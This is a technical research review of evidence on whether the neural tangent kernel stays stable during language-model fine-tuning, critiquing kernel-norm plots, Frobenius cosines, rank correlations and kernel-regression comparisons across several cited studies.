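These plots show only that the ordering of digits is fairly stable, which is a weaker result than a stable ordering of images. Relative stability concerns a fixed updating example, but each point on the plots averages 400 pairs of images, which can hide changes in order. For example, if the norms between one particular 4 and two particular 9s go from 10 and 30 to 30 and 10, their order reverses but their average is still 20.

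The kernel norm also depends on gradient length as well as similarity. An image with long gradients will tend to have a large kernel norm with every other image, whatever it looks like. Some of the steadiness could therefore come from certain digits having longer gradients throughout training. Dividing each pair's norm by the geometric mean of the two images' norms with themselves would remove most of this effect.

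Ren and Sutherland say the pairing is not strictly symmetric, and they attribute this to the adaptation matrix and the residual. Those factors can explain an asymmetry in the network's predictions, but neither is part of the kernel. Swapping the two examples only transposes K, which leaves its Frobenius norm unchanged, so the average norm for updating on 4s and observing 9s must equal the average for updating on 9s and observing 4s. The rankings can still be asymmetric, because 9 may be the closest digit to 4 even if some other digit is closer to 9 than 4 is.

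They also report that the area under these curves correlates strongly with the bumps in the network's predictions, but give no coefficient. In his thesis, Ren repeats the kernel plots and notes that the bumps gradually vanish as the network approaches convergence. The kernel's ordering persists during this period, so the bumps probably vanish because the residuals shrink and each image's own label comes to dominate its prediction. A pattern in the predictions can therefore disappear without a matching change in the kernel, which matters for the language-model evidence below.

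### Can late training stand in for fine-tuning?

Ren and Sutherland connect this experiment to fine-tuning by claiming that epochs 800 to 1,000 behave similarly to a fine-tuning stage. They base this on the loss curves and on the average change in the kernel between consecutive epochs, which is much smaller late in training than at the beginning.

The comparison has some merit because in both cases the network has already learned useful features and each update changes it only a little. This resembles the condition in Malladi and colleagues' theorem that fine-tuning starts close to a solution.

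But by epoch 800 the network has seen every training image 800 times, and it continues to train on the same images and labels. It has little left to learn, so its parameters barely move and the kernel barely changes. We would expect roughly the same stability from any network that has nearly finished training. Fine-tuning usually brings new data, and often a new task, on which the residuals are large at first, so stability in the last 200 epochs is little evidence of how the kernel would respond.

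The epoch-to-epoch change is also a poor measure of drift. A change of 5 per epoch is small relative to an average norm that reaches roughly 1,500, but 200 such changes in the same direction would add up to 1,000. Measuring the drift would require comparing the kernel at epoch 800 with the kernel at epoch 1,000.

A closer analogue would be to train on one set of digits and then switch to another. Ren uses a similar set-up elsewhere in his thesis to study how a network's hidden features adapt. He pretrains a four-layer network on MNIST and then transfers it to a distorted subset of the images. Making the same kernel measurement before and after the switch would test the assumption much better.

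### Twelve kinds of reply and six training runs

For language models, Ren and Sutherland used the two indirect measures from earlier in this report: LB, which is meant to be a lower bound on η²‖K‖², and SignDelta, the average change in log-probability. They tracked 12 types of reply to each prompt:

| Group | Replies |
|---|---|
| Reasonable replies to the prompt | The model's own reply before fine-tuning; the preferred reply; the less preferred reply; two ChatGPT rephrasings of each of the last two, one keeping the meaning and one keeping the format |
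| Ordinary English that does not answer the prompt | The preferred reply to another training prompt; the preferred reply to a test prompt; an unrelated sentence by ChatGPT |
| Scrambled text | The preferred reply with its words in random order; a ChatGPT sentence with its words in random order |

They repeated the measurements in six training runs. Five used supervised fine-tuning, each on a different type of reply. The sixth used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the preferred reply in each pair. The values below are approximate readings from their plots.

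| Training run | Highest LB | Range of SignDelta |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred replies | 10 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Less preferred replies | 9 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| ChatGPT rephrasings of preferred replies | 20 | 0 to 0.8 |
| ChatGPT rephrasings of less preferred replies | 20 | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Scrambled preferred replies | 50 | 0 to 2 |
| DPO on both replies | 10 | −0.25 to 0.1 |

Ren and Sutherland judge both measures relatively stable in all these settings, much like the MNIST curves. They especially note a clear pairing between the preferred reply and preferred replies to other training prompts.

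LB can become much larger when all the updates between two measurements push the predictions the same way, so the higher values for ChatGPT's rephrasings and for scrambled text need not mean that the kernel is larger there. Replies that share ChatGPT's style probably push in a common direction. Scrambled replies may do so even more, since each one teaches the model to expect words in no sensible order.

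The measuring interval also affects what the curves describe. The 500 tracked prompts come from the 5,000 training examples, and in the main experiments the model trains on 100 examples between measurements, only about 10 of which are tracked. For the other 490 or so tracked prompts, any change in the preferred reply comes from training on different prompts. The curve for "the preferred reply" therefore mixes a few direct effects with many indirect ones. The pairing with replies to other training prompts has the same problem, because the model also trains on those replies with their own prompts. A high value does not show that an update on one preferred reply strongly affects another.

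Each update in the DPO run involves two kernels, one between the observed reply and the preferred reply and one between the observed reply and the less preferred reply. Their effects partly cancel, so LB is not a lower bound on any single kernel. SignDelta is easier to interpret here. Summed over the run, it was negative for almost every type of reply and positive only for the preferred reply, at about 0.5, far below the positive totals in the supervised runs.

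### What changed order

In the supervised runs on ordinary language, LB showed a large influence on scrambled replies, especially near the end of fine-tuning, which suggests that relative influence shifted somewhat. SignDelta showed that this influence was negative, so training on normal replies made scrambled ones less probable.

The result also conflicts with what Ren and Sutherland expect in the paper's main text, which is that the kernel norm between a preferred reply and scrambled text is very small. On their account, scrambled replies get almost no upward pull and become less probable only because all probabilities must sum to one. But if LB is a lower bound, a large LB implies a large kernel norm.

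The requirement that probabilities sum to one also applies separately at each position in a reply. Raising the probability of "You" as the first word lowers the total probability of all other first words, including the one in the scrambled version. After that word, the scrambled reply has a context that never occurs in training on normal replies, so training can change the predictions there only if the kernel is nonzero. If the decline extends beyond the first word, scrambled text is therefore not far from ordinary replies as measured by the kernel, and the gradients of the two are related in a way that lowers the scrambled text's probability.

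By contrast, paraphrases first gained probability and later lost it. A ranking by kernel norm would not show this reversal.

Ren and Sutherland explain the reversal by the shrinking residual. As the model learns the preferred reply, the upward pull on its paraphrases weakens until the downward pressure exceeds it. However, the residual multiplies both effects in Proposition 1, so if every residual halved while A and K stayed fixed, every predicted change would halve and none would reverse. The explanation therefore works only if the residuals shrink unevenly. This could happen if the model learns the general style of the replies first and their particular words later, because the remaining updates would then mostly shift probability towards those words and away from the alternatives in the paraphrases. A change in the kernel could also produce the reversal, and the probability curves don't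 show which of the two is responsible.

### Which model the stability plots come from

Ren and Sutherland do not name the model or the dataset behind the plots of LB and SignDelta. Their experiments use four Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. So the model in the plots has at most 2.8 billion parameters, and possibly as few as 410 million.

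The model was a Pythia if the companion plot of the adaptation matrix's norm comes from the same runs, as seems likely. The plot's values of 230 to 290 fit ‖A‖ for Pythia's vocabulary, whereas Qwen1.5's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens would put ‖A‖ between about 390 and 551. The plot doesn't show which Pythia model it was, because all four have about the same vocabulary size.

Ren and Sutherland support the claim that the results hold across model sizes with a different kind of evidence, curves of log-probability during training. For supervised fine-tuning, they plot these curves for five models (the four Pythias and the smaller Qwen) on two datasets of prompts with preferred and less preferred replies. For DPO, they plot them for four models. The larger Qwen appears in a separate experiment on improving preference tuning. The trends are similar across models, with slight differences between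 the Pythia and Qwen families, for instance on the unrelated ChatGPT sentence.

These curves are only indirect evidence about the kernel, because they combine its effect with those of A, G and thousands of updates. They also compare different models, while the assumption is about one model at different times. The curves would also be consistent if the kernel's structure changed during fine-tuning in the same way in every model.

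One comparison among the curves is more relevant to relative influence. When the model trained on preferred replies, ChatGPT's rephrasings of those replies lost probability more slowly than the model's own original reply, but rephrasings of the less preferred replies did not. When Ren and Sutherland instead trained Pythia-1.4B on the less preferred replies, the pattern reversed. The type of reply that training supports therefore depends on the type of reply in the update, as expected if the kernel captures similarity between them. However, the effect was small, and they judged it by comparing the slopes of curves.

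Ren's thesis adds little evidence that relative influence is stable in language models. He specifies slightly more precisely that it is stable "w.r.t. ranking", and reports consistent trends in models with 410 million to 3 billion parameters. But the stability plots he reproduces are for MNIST, and for language models he relies on probability curves.

### Turning the plots into numbers

In both experiments, the evidence for stability is how the lines look. To measure stability, one could rank the observed examples by kernel norm at two points in training, separately for each updating example, and compute Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

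Ren and Sutherland had already computed everything this requires for MNIST. Each of the 200 images gives a ranking of the other 199 at every epoch, so one could report how the correlation between an image's ranking at, for example, epoch 50 and its later rankings falls over time, both for the typical image and for the least stable ones. For the averages by digit, one could also estimate how much of any disagreement is noise by splitting the 20 images of each digit into two halves and correlating their rankings at the same epoch. A correlation of 0.9 between epochs would be impressive if the two halves agreed no better than that, but less so if they agreed almost perfectly.

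The Spearman correlation between two rankings can be high even when the most strongly influenced digit changes. With ten digits, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.99. If the top digit falls to fifth place and the next four each move up one, the correlation is still 0.88. The share of the top few places that stay the same would be a useful second statistic.

For language models, a rank correlation of the existing LB curves would be easy to compute but would have the same problems as the curves. A better test would save the model at several points during fine-tuning. From each saved copy, one would take a single step on one example, record the changes on a fixed set of replies, and restore the copy before trying the next example. With 100 updating examples and three saved copies, this needs 300 trial steps, about a quarter as many as one pass over Ren and Sutherland's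 training data, plus an evaluation of the replies after each step. The resulting rankings would still depend on A and G as well as the kernel K. To isolate K, one could replace the residual with the same fixed vectors at every saved copy and compare the changes in the logits.

### How later work uses the result

Other researchers have cited these checks with more confidence than the results support. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a paper on models that process both images and text, says Ren and Sutherland "validated" the relaxed assumption for language-model fine-tuning. It then notes that post-training takes far fewer steps than pretraining, and calls it a reasonable hypothesis that the relative influence between two examples stays similar across the two stages.

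That hypothesis goes beyond the original experiments. Ren and Sutherland compared different moments within the same training run, but never compared a model's kernel during pretraining with its kernel during fine-tuning. Taking only a few steps helps keep the kernel stable but isn't enough on its own. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* later provided more direct evidence by measuring the kernel during language-model fine-tuning, and found that it changes but keeps nearly the same direction.

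## What have direct measurements found in larger models, and does size matter?

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* provides the most direct evidence on kernel stability in large language models. Before fine-tuning, the researchers compute a kernel matrix on a fixed set of inputs, with one number for each pair. They recompute the matrix after each epoch and take its Frobenius cosine with the starting one. Slow drift adds up in these comparisons, whereas it could go unnoticed in Ren and Sutherland's comparison of consecutive epochs on MNIST.

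The main runs fine-tune Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA in four domains. Each value in the table is a mean over three runs.

| Domain | Llama, epoch 1 | Llama, epoch 10 | Qwen, epoch 1 | Qwen, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sentiment | 0.9793 | 0.9991 | 0.9991 | 0.9973 |
| Medical questions | 0.9991 | 0.9938 | 0.9992 | 0.9789 |
| Legal inference | 0.9997 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 | 0.9991 |
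| Depression diagnosis | 0.9996 | 0.9983 | 0.9995 | 0.9978 |

A second set of runs uses 100 inputs from the financial task to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning and with IA3, which trains only small vectors that rescale some of the model's internal activations. It adds Hermes3-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, which DeepSeek trained on the outputs of a much larger reasoning model. Each cell gives the cosine after the first epoch and after the tenth.

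| Model | LoRA | IA3 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.9594, 0.9991 | 1.0000, 0.9988 | 0.9971, 0.9961 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9991, 0.9975 | 1.0000, 1.0000 | 0.9878, 0.9853 |
| Hermes3-8B | 0.9918, 0.9915 | 1.0000, 0.9992 | 0.9899, 0.9883 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.9995, 0.9989 | 1.0000, 0.9999 | 0.9989, 0.9979 |

Across all epochs, the two sets contain 200 cosines, and 178 exceed 0.99. Of the other 22, 19 come from full fine-tuning of Qwen and Hermes. In both models, the cosine drops to about 0.99 in the first epoch and changes little afterwards. The remaining three are isolated dips in LoRA runs.

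In the medical runs, by contrast, the cosine falls steadily, from 0.9991 to 0.9938 for Llama and from 0.9992 to 0.9922 by the ninth epoch for Qwen. The kernel was probably still slowly changing direction when these runs ended.

The researchers also trained Llama on the financial task for 50 epochs at different learning rates. At 0.0002 and 0.002, the cosine stayed between 0.9976 and 0.9997. At 0.02, training diverged and the kernel became undefined. The last 40 epochs are weaker evidence than they seem, as are the late epochs on MNIST, because a model that has already fitted a small training set barely changes.

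The number of updates matters more than the number of epochs, and it may be small. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers typically fine-tune on 1,000 examples from a domain, and their listed LoRA settings use 256 examples per update. If the kernel runs did the same, they made about four updates per epoch, or about 40 in ten epochs, compared with 1,250 in a single pass of Ren and Sutherland's experiments. The 50-epoch run with the smallest batches is more informative because it made at least 1,500 updates, if it also used 1,000 examples. Its lowest reported cosine was 0.9976.

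A model's behaviour can change a lot even when its kernel is stable. In the paper's main experiments, fine-tuning on 1,000 domain examples lowered Llama's accuracy on ContractNLI, a legal inference task, from 59.9% to 41.1%. It raised accuracy on one financial sentiment task from 57.2% to 69.3%. The legal kernel had a cosine of at least 0.9994 throughout its ten epochs. This is compatible with the theory, because outputs can change a lot under a fixed kernel if the residuals are large or persistent.

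### What a high cosine leaves open

The cosine does not change if the kernel doubles in size, so these tables are evidence that the kernel's direction is stable, but not that the kernel is constant. Testing whether it is constant requires absolute differences, which *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports for a vision transformer during 800 epochs of training, using ten fixed training examples. The distance between the current kernel and a fixed reference kernel falls sharply within 50 epochs and then stays near zero. This shows that a kernel can stabilize during ordinary training, but the experiment did not test whether it remains stable when the data change.

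The uncentred cosine is a bigger problem for the tables above. A large component shared by all pairs can hide changes in the differences between pairs, as in the earlier kernel for three examples.

To see how much this could matter, split each kernel matrix into a constant matrix, with the same value for every pair, and a remainder. Let s be the constant part's share of the squared Frobenius norm, and let r be the cosine between the remainders before and after training. If the constant part does not change and the remainder keeps its size, then

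cosine = s + (1 − s) r

For 100 inputs whose feature cosines have the mean and spread that Tomihari found in Pythia-2.8B, s would be about 98%, and with the mean and spread found in Qwen2.5-3B, it would be about 81%. The next table shows what the reported cosines would then imply for r.

| Share of the constant part | Reported cosine 0.999 | Reported cosine 0.995 | Reported cosine 0.985 |
|---|---|---|---|
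| 80% | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.925 |
| 98% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

So an uncentred cosine of 0.999 is fairly reassuring in both cases. But a value of 0.985, roughly that for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, could reflect either an almost complete rearrangement of the differences between pairs or a change in the constant part that leaves those differences intact.

Even an obviously wrong kernel can score high. If we randomly reorder the 100 inputs in the matrix of Pythia-like feature cosines, we lose all information about which inputs are similar, but the cosine between the shuffled and original matrices is still about 0.98. For the Qwen2.5-like matrix, it is about 0.81.

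These figures describe final-layer features, not the full kernel, so they only illustrate the scale of the problem. The LoRA kernels also lack the representation part, which depends directly on those features. Still, 100 inputs from one financial task probably resemble each other more than Tomihari's varied prompts do. The steady decline in the medical runs could also be explained either way. The kernel may have changed more in those runs, or the medical questions may have less in common, which would make the same amount of change easier to see.

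Both problems can be solved without computing new gradients once the kernel matrices exist. Centring a kernel means subtracting from each entry the means of its row and column, then adding back the overall mean. The shuffled comparison gives a baseline for the uncentred version.

If the tables use the paper's shortcut of summing all the logits, they show stability only for the common shift that softmax removes. The components that change probabilities could behave differently. A measurement on random combinations of logits whose coefficients sum to zero would be much more convincing, especially for the full fine-tuning runs.

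#### Measures that leave out the shared component

An uncentred cosine can miss an important change in the kernel. Suppose a task has two equally common classes. Before fine-tuning, the kernel is 0.62 for two inputs of the same class and 0.58 for two inputs of different classes. Afterwards, the values are 0.66 and 0.54. The gap between the same-class and different-class values has tripled, which matters a great deal for learning to separate the classes, but the cosine between the kernels before and after fine-tuning is 0.998.

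Kernel-target alignment is sensitive to this. It is the cosine between the kernel and a matrix with +1 for every pair of examples with the same label and −1 for every other pair. If the classes are balanced, a component shared by all pairs adds nothing to the inner product with that matrix. In the example, the alignment rises from 0.03 to 0.10.

*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports this measure for BERT-small, a small text model, during fine-tuning on 1,024 film reviews. The alignment rose at every learning rate tested, so fine-tuning does move the kernel toward the task in at least one language model. This doesn't contradict the high cosines above, since BERT-small is a much smaller model on a different task, and this kind of change might barely affect an uncentred cosine. But those cosines don't show that fine-tuning leaves the kernel's useful structure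 unchanged.

Earlier work on training from scratch shows that such a change in the kernel's direction can have practical effects. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) compares a real network with a simulation that keeps the initial kernel fixed. The real network's loss fell significantly faster. Scaling the initial kernel up to its final size did not close the gap, so the kernel's growth alone could not explain it, and the change in direction contributed.

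Testing relative stability requires rank correlations instead. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses them on a related quantity, a contribution score for each training example, defined relative to the final parameters of a pretraining run. It measures how the scores change when an earlier checkpoint replaces the final parameters as the reference. The experiment uses Pythia-1.4B, 1,000 examples and five stretches of training.

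The rankings produced with the reference checkpoints at step 140,000 and step 143,000, the last one, had a rank correlation of 0.997 and shared 97% of their top-scoring 5% of examples. Much earlier reference checkpoints gave markedly different rankings. These results are from pretraining, and the scores are not kernel entries, but rank correlation and top-5% overlap would also suit the fine-tuning experiments.

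### Does LoRA's zero start explain the dips?

The lowest cosine in the tables, 0.9594, comes after Llama's first epoch with LoRA on the financial task. It returns to 0.9993 by the second epoch. The main runs contain a similar dip, with a mean of 0.9793 and a standard deviation of 0.0281 across three runs. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, one run must have fallen to about 0.94 or 0.95 while the other two stayed at about 0.99 or higher.

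One possible cause is the zero start of LoRA's matrix B. As *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) points out, the gradient of each LoRA matrix depends on the size of the other, so A contributes to the kernel only once B has grown. For a single output and a single weight matrix, let h be the activations that enter the matrix and δ the gradient of the output with respect to what leaves it. Apart from a constant factor, the LoRA kernel at one token position is

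K = (δ_o · δ_u)(Ah_o · Ah_u) + (Bᵀδ_o · Bᵀδ_u)(h_o · h_u)

The first term comes from the gradient of B and the second from the gradient of A, so only the first is present at the start. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) derives the kernel at this point and finds that a layer's own contribution is the same as in full fine-tuning, except that A transforms the activations first.

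The dips do not fit the pattern expected from the second term, although its appearance could lower the cosine. The cosine recovers within one epoch, but the term should persist as long as B is nonzero. B also starts at zero in all the standard LoRA runs, yet after the first epoch the cosine is above 0.999 for Qwen and DeepSeek on the same task and for Llama in the other three domains. In the 50-epoch experiments, Llama shows no dip on the financial task either, even at a learning rate of 0.002.

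The other isolated dip comes far too late, long after B had moved away from zero. Qwen's mean in the medical runs falls from 0.9922 after nine epochs to 0.9789 after ten, with a standard deviation of 0.0196, so one run probably fell to about 0.95.

Hermes comes closest to the expected pattern, since its cosine drops to 0.992 in the first epoch of LoRA and stays there. But its cosine also drops to 0.990 under full fine-tuning, where no matrix starts at zero. The second term may have little effect on the kernel's direction and mostly change its size, because both terms tend to be large for pairs of inputs with similar activations and similar gradients.

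A temporary change in a few examples could produce the same numbers. Suppose that all 100 inputs have gradients of equal length, with a cosine of 0.6 between any two. If one input's gradient triples in length and nothing else changes, the Frobenius cosine falls to 0.96. It returns to 1 when that gradient returns to its original length. The Frobenius cosine weights examples with long gradients heavily, so an unstable checkpoint or a single unusual input can visibly change it.

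Dividing each kernel entry by the lengths of the two gradients would test this explanation, since the dip would disappear if only the lengths had changed. Without that comparison, the cause remains unclear. The training settings don't clarify it, because the paper gives two different defaults. The table of LoRA settings lists a learning rate of 0.0005 and a batch size of 8 per processor, but the description of the 50-epoch runs gives 0.0002 and 32.

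### Are larger models more stable?

Theory gives some reason to expect this. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, the limit on the gap between a fine-tuned network and its linearised version shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width. Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B have 4,096 features per layer, compared with 1,536 for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. If the same constants applied to all three models, the limit would be about 1.6 times tighter for the two larger ones.

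The measurements after ten epochs of full fine-tuning show the opposite. They are easier to compare as angles between the initial and final kernels.

| Model | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.9979 | 3.7° |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.9961 | 5.1° |
| Hermes3-8B | 0.9883 | 8.8° |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9853 | 9.8° |

The smallest model's kernel changed direction the least. The pattern is less regular with LoRA, where DeepSeek was at 0.9989 after ten epochs, just below Llama at 0.9991 and above the other two models. These data therefore don't show that stability increases with size.

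They don't show that it decreases either, because there is only one small model, each value comes from a single run, and the models differ in much more than size. Hermes and Llama have the same number of parameters and nearly the same architecture, but their angles differ by 3.7°, more than the 1.4° between Llama and the model with 1.5 billion parameters. The difference between Hermes and Llama, most likely in their training before this experiment, seems to matter at least as much as a fivefold difference in size.

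The learning rate also complicates the comparison, because a rate that is moderate for one model can be high for another, and a model that moves further from its starting point will usually have a less stable kernel. A fair comparison would have to match the models on something like the reduction in loss, or tune the rate separately for each. The shared component could also differ between models. If it is larger in DeepSeek's kernel, that kernel's uncentred cosine would be higher even if the rest of the kernel changed just as much.

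Experiments with CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, provide some indirect support for the theory. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning with training the linearised model, whose kernel is constant by construction. Ordinary fine-tuning was always more accurate, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. The thesis attributes this to stronger kernel behaviour in larger, more overparameterised models. The advantage may instead have shrunk because larger models start out more accurate, which leaves less room for any two methods to differ. Accuracy also depends only on the top answer, so two models can be equally accurate after quite different training.

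### Gradients during pretraining

The clearest trend with size comes from measuring gradients, not the kernel. In *ALinFiK*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how early in training one can judge the value of a training example. They used pretraining checkpoints of Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. For each of 500 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies, they computed the gradient of the loss at 12 checkpoints and took the cosine between gradients at consecutive checkpoints.

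The cosine began near zero, stabilised by step 5,000, and was close to 1 by step 50,000 in all four models. It approached 1 sooner in larger models.

This measurement follows one example's gradient over time, while the kernel compares the gradients of two examples at the same time. The kernel would stay constant if every gradient kept its direction and length, but it could also stay constant if all the gradients rotated together, because that would not change any inner product between them. Unlike the kernel measurements, this one uses gradients of the loss, so it also depends on the residuals.

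The third difference is the most important, because the total change can be large even when consecutive checkpoints differ little. Suppose the cosine between consecutive gradients is always 0.99, an angle of about 8°. After ten intervals, the cosine with the first gradient would be about 0.90 if the changes were in unrelated directions, but only 0.16 if they all continued in the same direction. Pan and colleagues also argue mathematically that the gradient's direction stays the same from early training to the end. However, their argument treats the terms that would describe a change of direction as negligible, so the claim depends on the measurements.

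The trend with size may also have a simpler explanation. EleutherAI trained the larger Pythia models with lower learning rates, and the rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model was about half that for the smallest of these four. With smaller steps, a gradient would tend to change direction less between checkpoints, whatever the model's size.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether examples with longer gradients stay that way during training. They compared 500 pairs of examples at 20 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model. In about 90% of pairs, the same example had the longer gradient at nearly every checkpoint. They reported this for only one model size, so we can't tell from it whether scale matters.

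The order of influence can change even when the gradients' directions and the order of their lengths stay the same. Suppose the gradients of two training examples have lengths of 3 and 2, and cosines of 0.5 and 0.6 with a test example's gradient of length 1. Their inner products with the test gradient are 1.5 and 1.2, so the first example has more influence. If the first gradient then shrinks to a length of 2.2 without changing direction, its inner product falls to 1.1, and the second example has more influence even though its gradient is still shorter.

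The Pythia models would suit a controlled test of size because they were all pretrained on the same data in the same order. One could fine-tune each model on the same task to the same loss, then compute centred cosines and rank correlations against the starting kernel.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Other studies compare model sizes directly, but they test whether training examples have the same influence in a small model as in a large one. If they do, researchers can compute influence on the small model, with less compute, and use the results for the large one.

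In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) build smaller stand-ins for models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They compress the large model's weight matrices to keep the directions that matter most for gradients, then train the compressed model to match the original's gradients and outputs. The influence score for a training example is the cosine between its loss gradient and the average gradient on a validation set.

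In one preliminary experiment, they compressed a four-layer network with a standard method and compared its influence scores with those of the original. Under mild compression, the loss stayed fairly stable, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores fell much faster. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well but differ in which examples influence each other.

For the language models, Chen and colleagues report accuracy instead of that correlation. They select data with the stand-in, then fine-tune the large model on it. With Llama3.2-3B as the target, the average score was 48.97 when a compressed version with 2.5 billion parameters selected the data, 49.05 when the target selected its own, and 47.35 when the ready-made Llama3.2-1B selected it.

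These scores are a poor measure of how well influence carries over between model sizes. With Qwen3-4B as the target, data selected using a stand-in model with 3.1 billion parameters led to a score of 65.32, compared with 64.69 for data selected using the target itself. A stand-in that reproduced the target's ranking exactly would have selected the same data and scored the same, apart from random variation. A higher score can therefore come from a ranking that differs more from the target's.

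Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, come closer to a controlled series. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters from scratch on each of ten datasets, then measured the loss on six test sets. A dataset that helped the largest model on a test set usually helped the smaller ones too. The correlation was high even for models with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute than the largest. It was weaker for two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially with the smallest models. Small and large models' losses on individual examples also matched less closely on SQuAD than on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings.

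The losses reflect whole training runs on different data, and many features of the data could affect large and small models alike even if their kernels differ. A second experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues is more relevant because it uses TRAK, which linearises a trained model around its final parameters, so its estimates depend on gradients of the model's output, as the eNTK does. They applied TRAK to image classifiers of the same design but different widths, and tested how well the estimates predicted the widest network's outputs after training on different subsets of the data.

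On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.21 with estimates from the widest network itself and at least 0.19 with estimates from smaller networks, even those 1,000 times smaller. Gradients from the small networks were therefore nearly as informative as those from the large one, but neither was very informative, so the two sets of estimates could still differ considerably. The experiment also compares networks only after training. The kernels of a narrow and a wide network could end up similar even if both had changed a great deal during training.

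## When does fine-tuning depart from what a fixed kernel predicts?

The cosines in the previous section compare a kernel with an earlier version of itself. We can also use a fixed kernel to predict the result of fine-tuning, then compare the prediction with the actual result. Malladi and colleagues did this in 2023 with RoBERTa-base on their 14 classification tasks, using 16 or 64 training examples per class and five random training sets of each size.

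### Kernel regression against real fine-tuning

For each training set, they computed the kernel before fine-tuning and used it to fit a classifier. For a new input, the classifier adds a weighted sum of the input's kernel values with the training examples to the pretrained model's logits. If the kernel stays constant during fine-tuning, this classifier and the fine-tuned model should be about equally accurate. They paired the ordinary kernel with plain gradient descent and the sign-based kernels with Adam. The table gives accuracies in per cent with 64 examples per class, using the symmetric sign-based kernel.

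| Task | Gradient descent | Ordinary kernel | Adam | Sign-based kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (CR) | 94.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 85.9 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 72.8 | 67.3 | 74.2 | 65.4 |
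| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 | 67.9 | 60.8 |
| The same, for image captions (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 | 76.9 | 64.1 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 | 92.6 | 82.0 |

The kernel comes within two points of fine-tuning on the first four tasks but falls 7 to 15 points short on the last three. The larger gaps occur on the same tasks with both optimisers, so the choice of kernel formula is probably not the main cause.

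If the kernel stays constant during fine-tuning, kernel regression and fine-tuning must have similar accuracy. But similar accuracy doesn't prove that the kernel stayed constant, because fine-tuning may reach an equally good solution in a different way. With 16 examples per class, kernel regression was slightly more accurate than fine-tuning on a second set of film reviews (84.7% against 83.2%). Malladi and colleagues suggest that kernel regression can give unusual training examples less weight.

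### What the prompt changes

Their theory predicts kernel behaviour when a prompt turns the task into something the model already does well. To test this, they repeated the comparison without a prompt, replacing the fill-in-the-blank format with a new classifier layer. They trained that layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model, which gave the unprompted version a reasonable starting point. These results are for gradient descent with 64 examples per class.

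| Task | Prompt: fine-tuned | Prompt: kernel | No prompt: fine-tuned | No prompt: kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
| CR | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 82.6 |
| QNLI | 72.8 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 54.4 |
| TREC | 93.2 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 81.9 |

Removing the prompt reduces the kernel's performance much more than fine-tuning's on the first three tasks. A poor prompt has a similar effect. When Malladi and colleagues put the blank straight after a film review, without the words "It was", fine-tuning on 16 examples per class still reached 88.1%, but the kernel fell from 88.3% to 78.3%. Fine-tuning can apparently adapt the model's features to an awkward format, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

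TREC is an exception, since its kernel works better without the prompt at all three training-set sizes. This contradicts the researchers' claim that kernels with a prompt consistently outperform those without one, but it fits their explanation for TREC's poor results. The prompt is only a blank and a colon in front of the question, which gives little indication of what belongs in the blank.

Malladi and colleagues offer similar explanations for other failures. In MNLI and SNLI, for example, the prompt puts "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" between the two sentences, and "Maybe" often makes the result ungrammatical. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and the explanations don't account for everything. The kernel comes closer to fine-tuning on QNLI and RTE (a two-way version of the same kind of task) than on MNLI and SNLI. The reverse should be true if starting close to the answer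 were what mattered. Before fine-tuning, the model already scores 48% on MNLI and 50% on SNLI, where guessing would give about 33%, but its 51% on QNLI and 53% on RTE are barely better than guessing. Malladi and colleagues leave this as an open puzzle.

### Testing linearisation and fixed features separately

To study the path of fine-tuning more directly, they took the parameter change that fine-tuning had actually produced and multiplied it by the pretrained gradients:

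f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ_fine-tuned − θ₀)

This extrapolation would reproduce the fine-tuned model's outputs if the gradients stayed constant during fine-tuning. It does not involve training the linearised model. The next table shows how much of the improvement the extrapolation recovers for Adam with 64 examples per class. SST-5 is a five-class version of SST-2.

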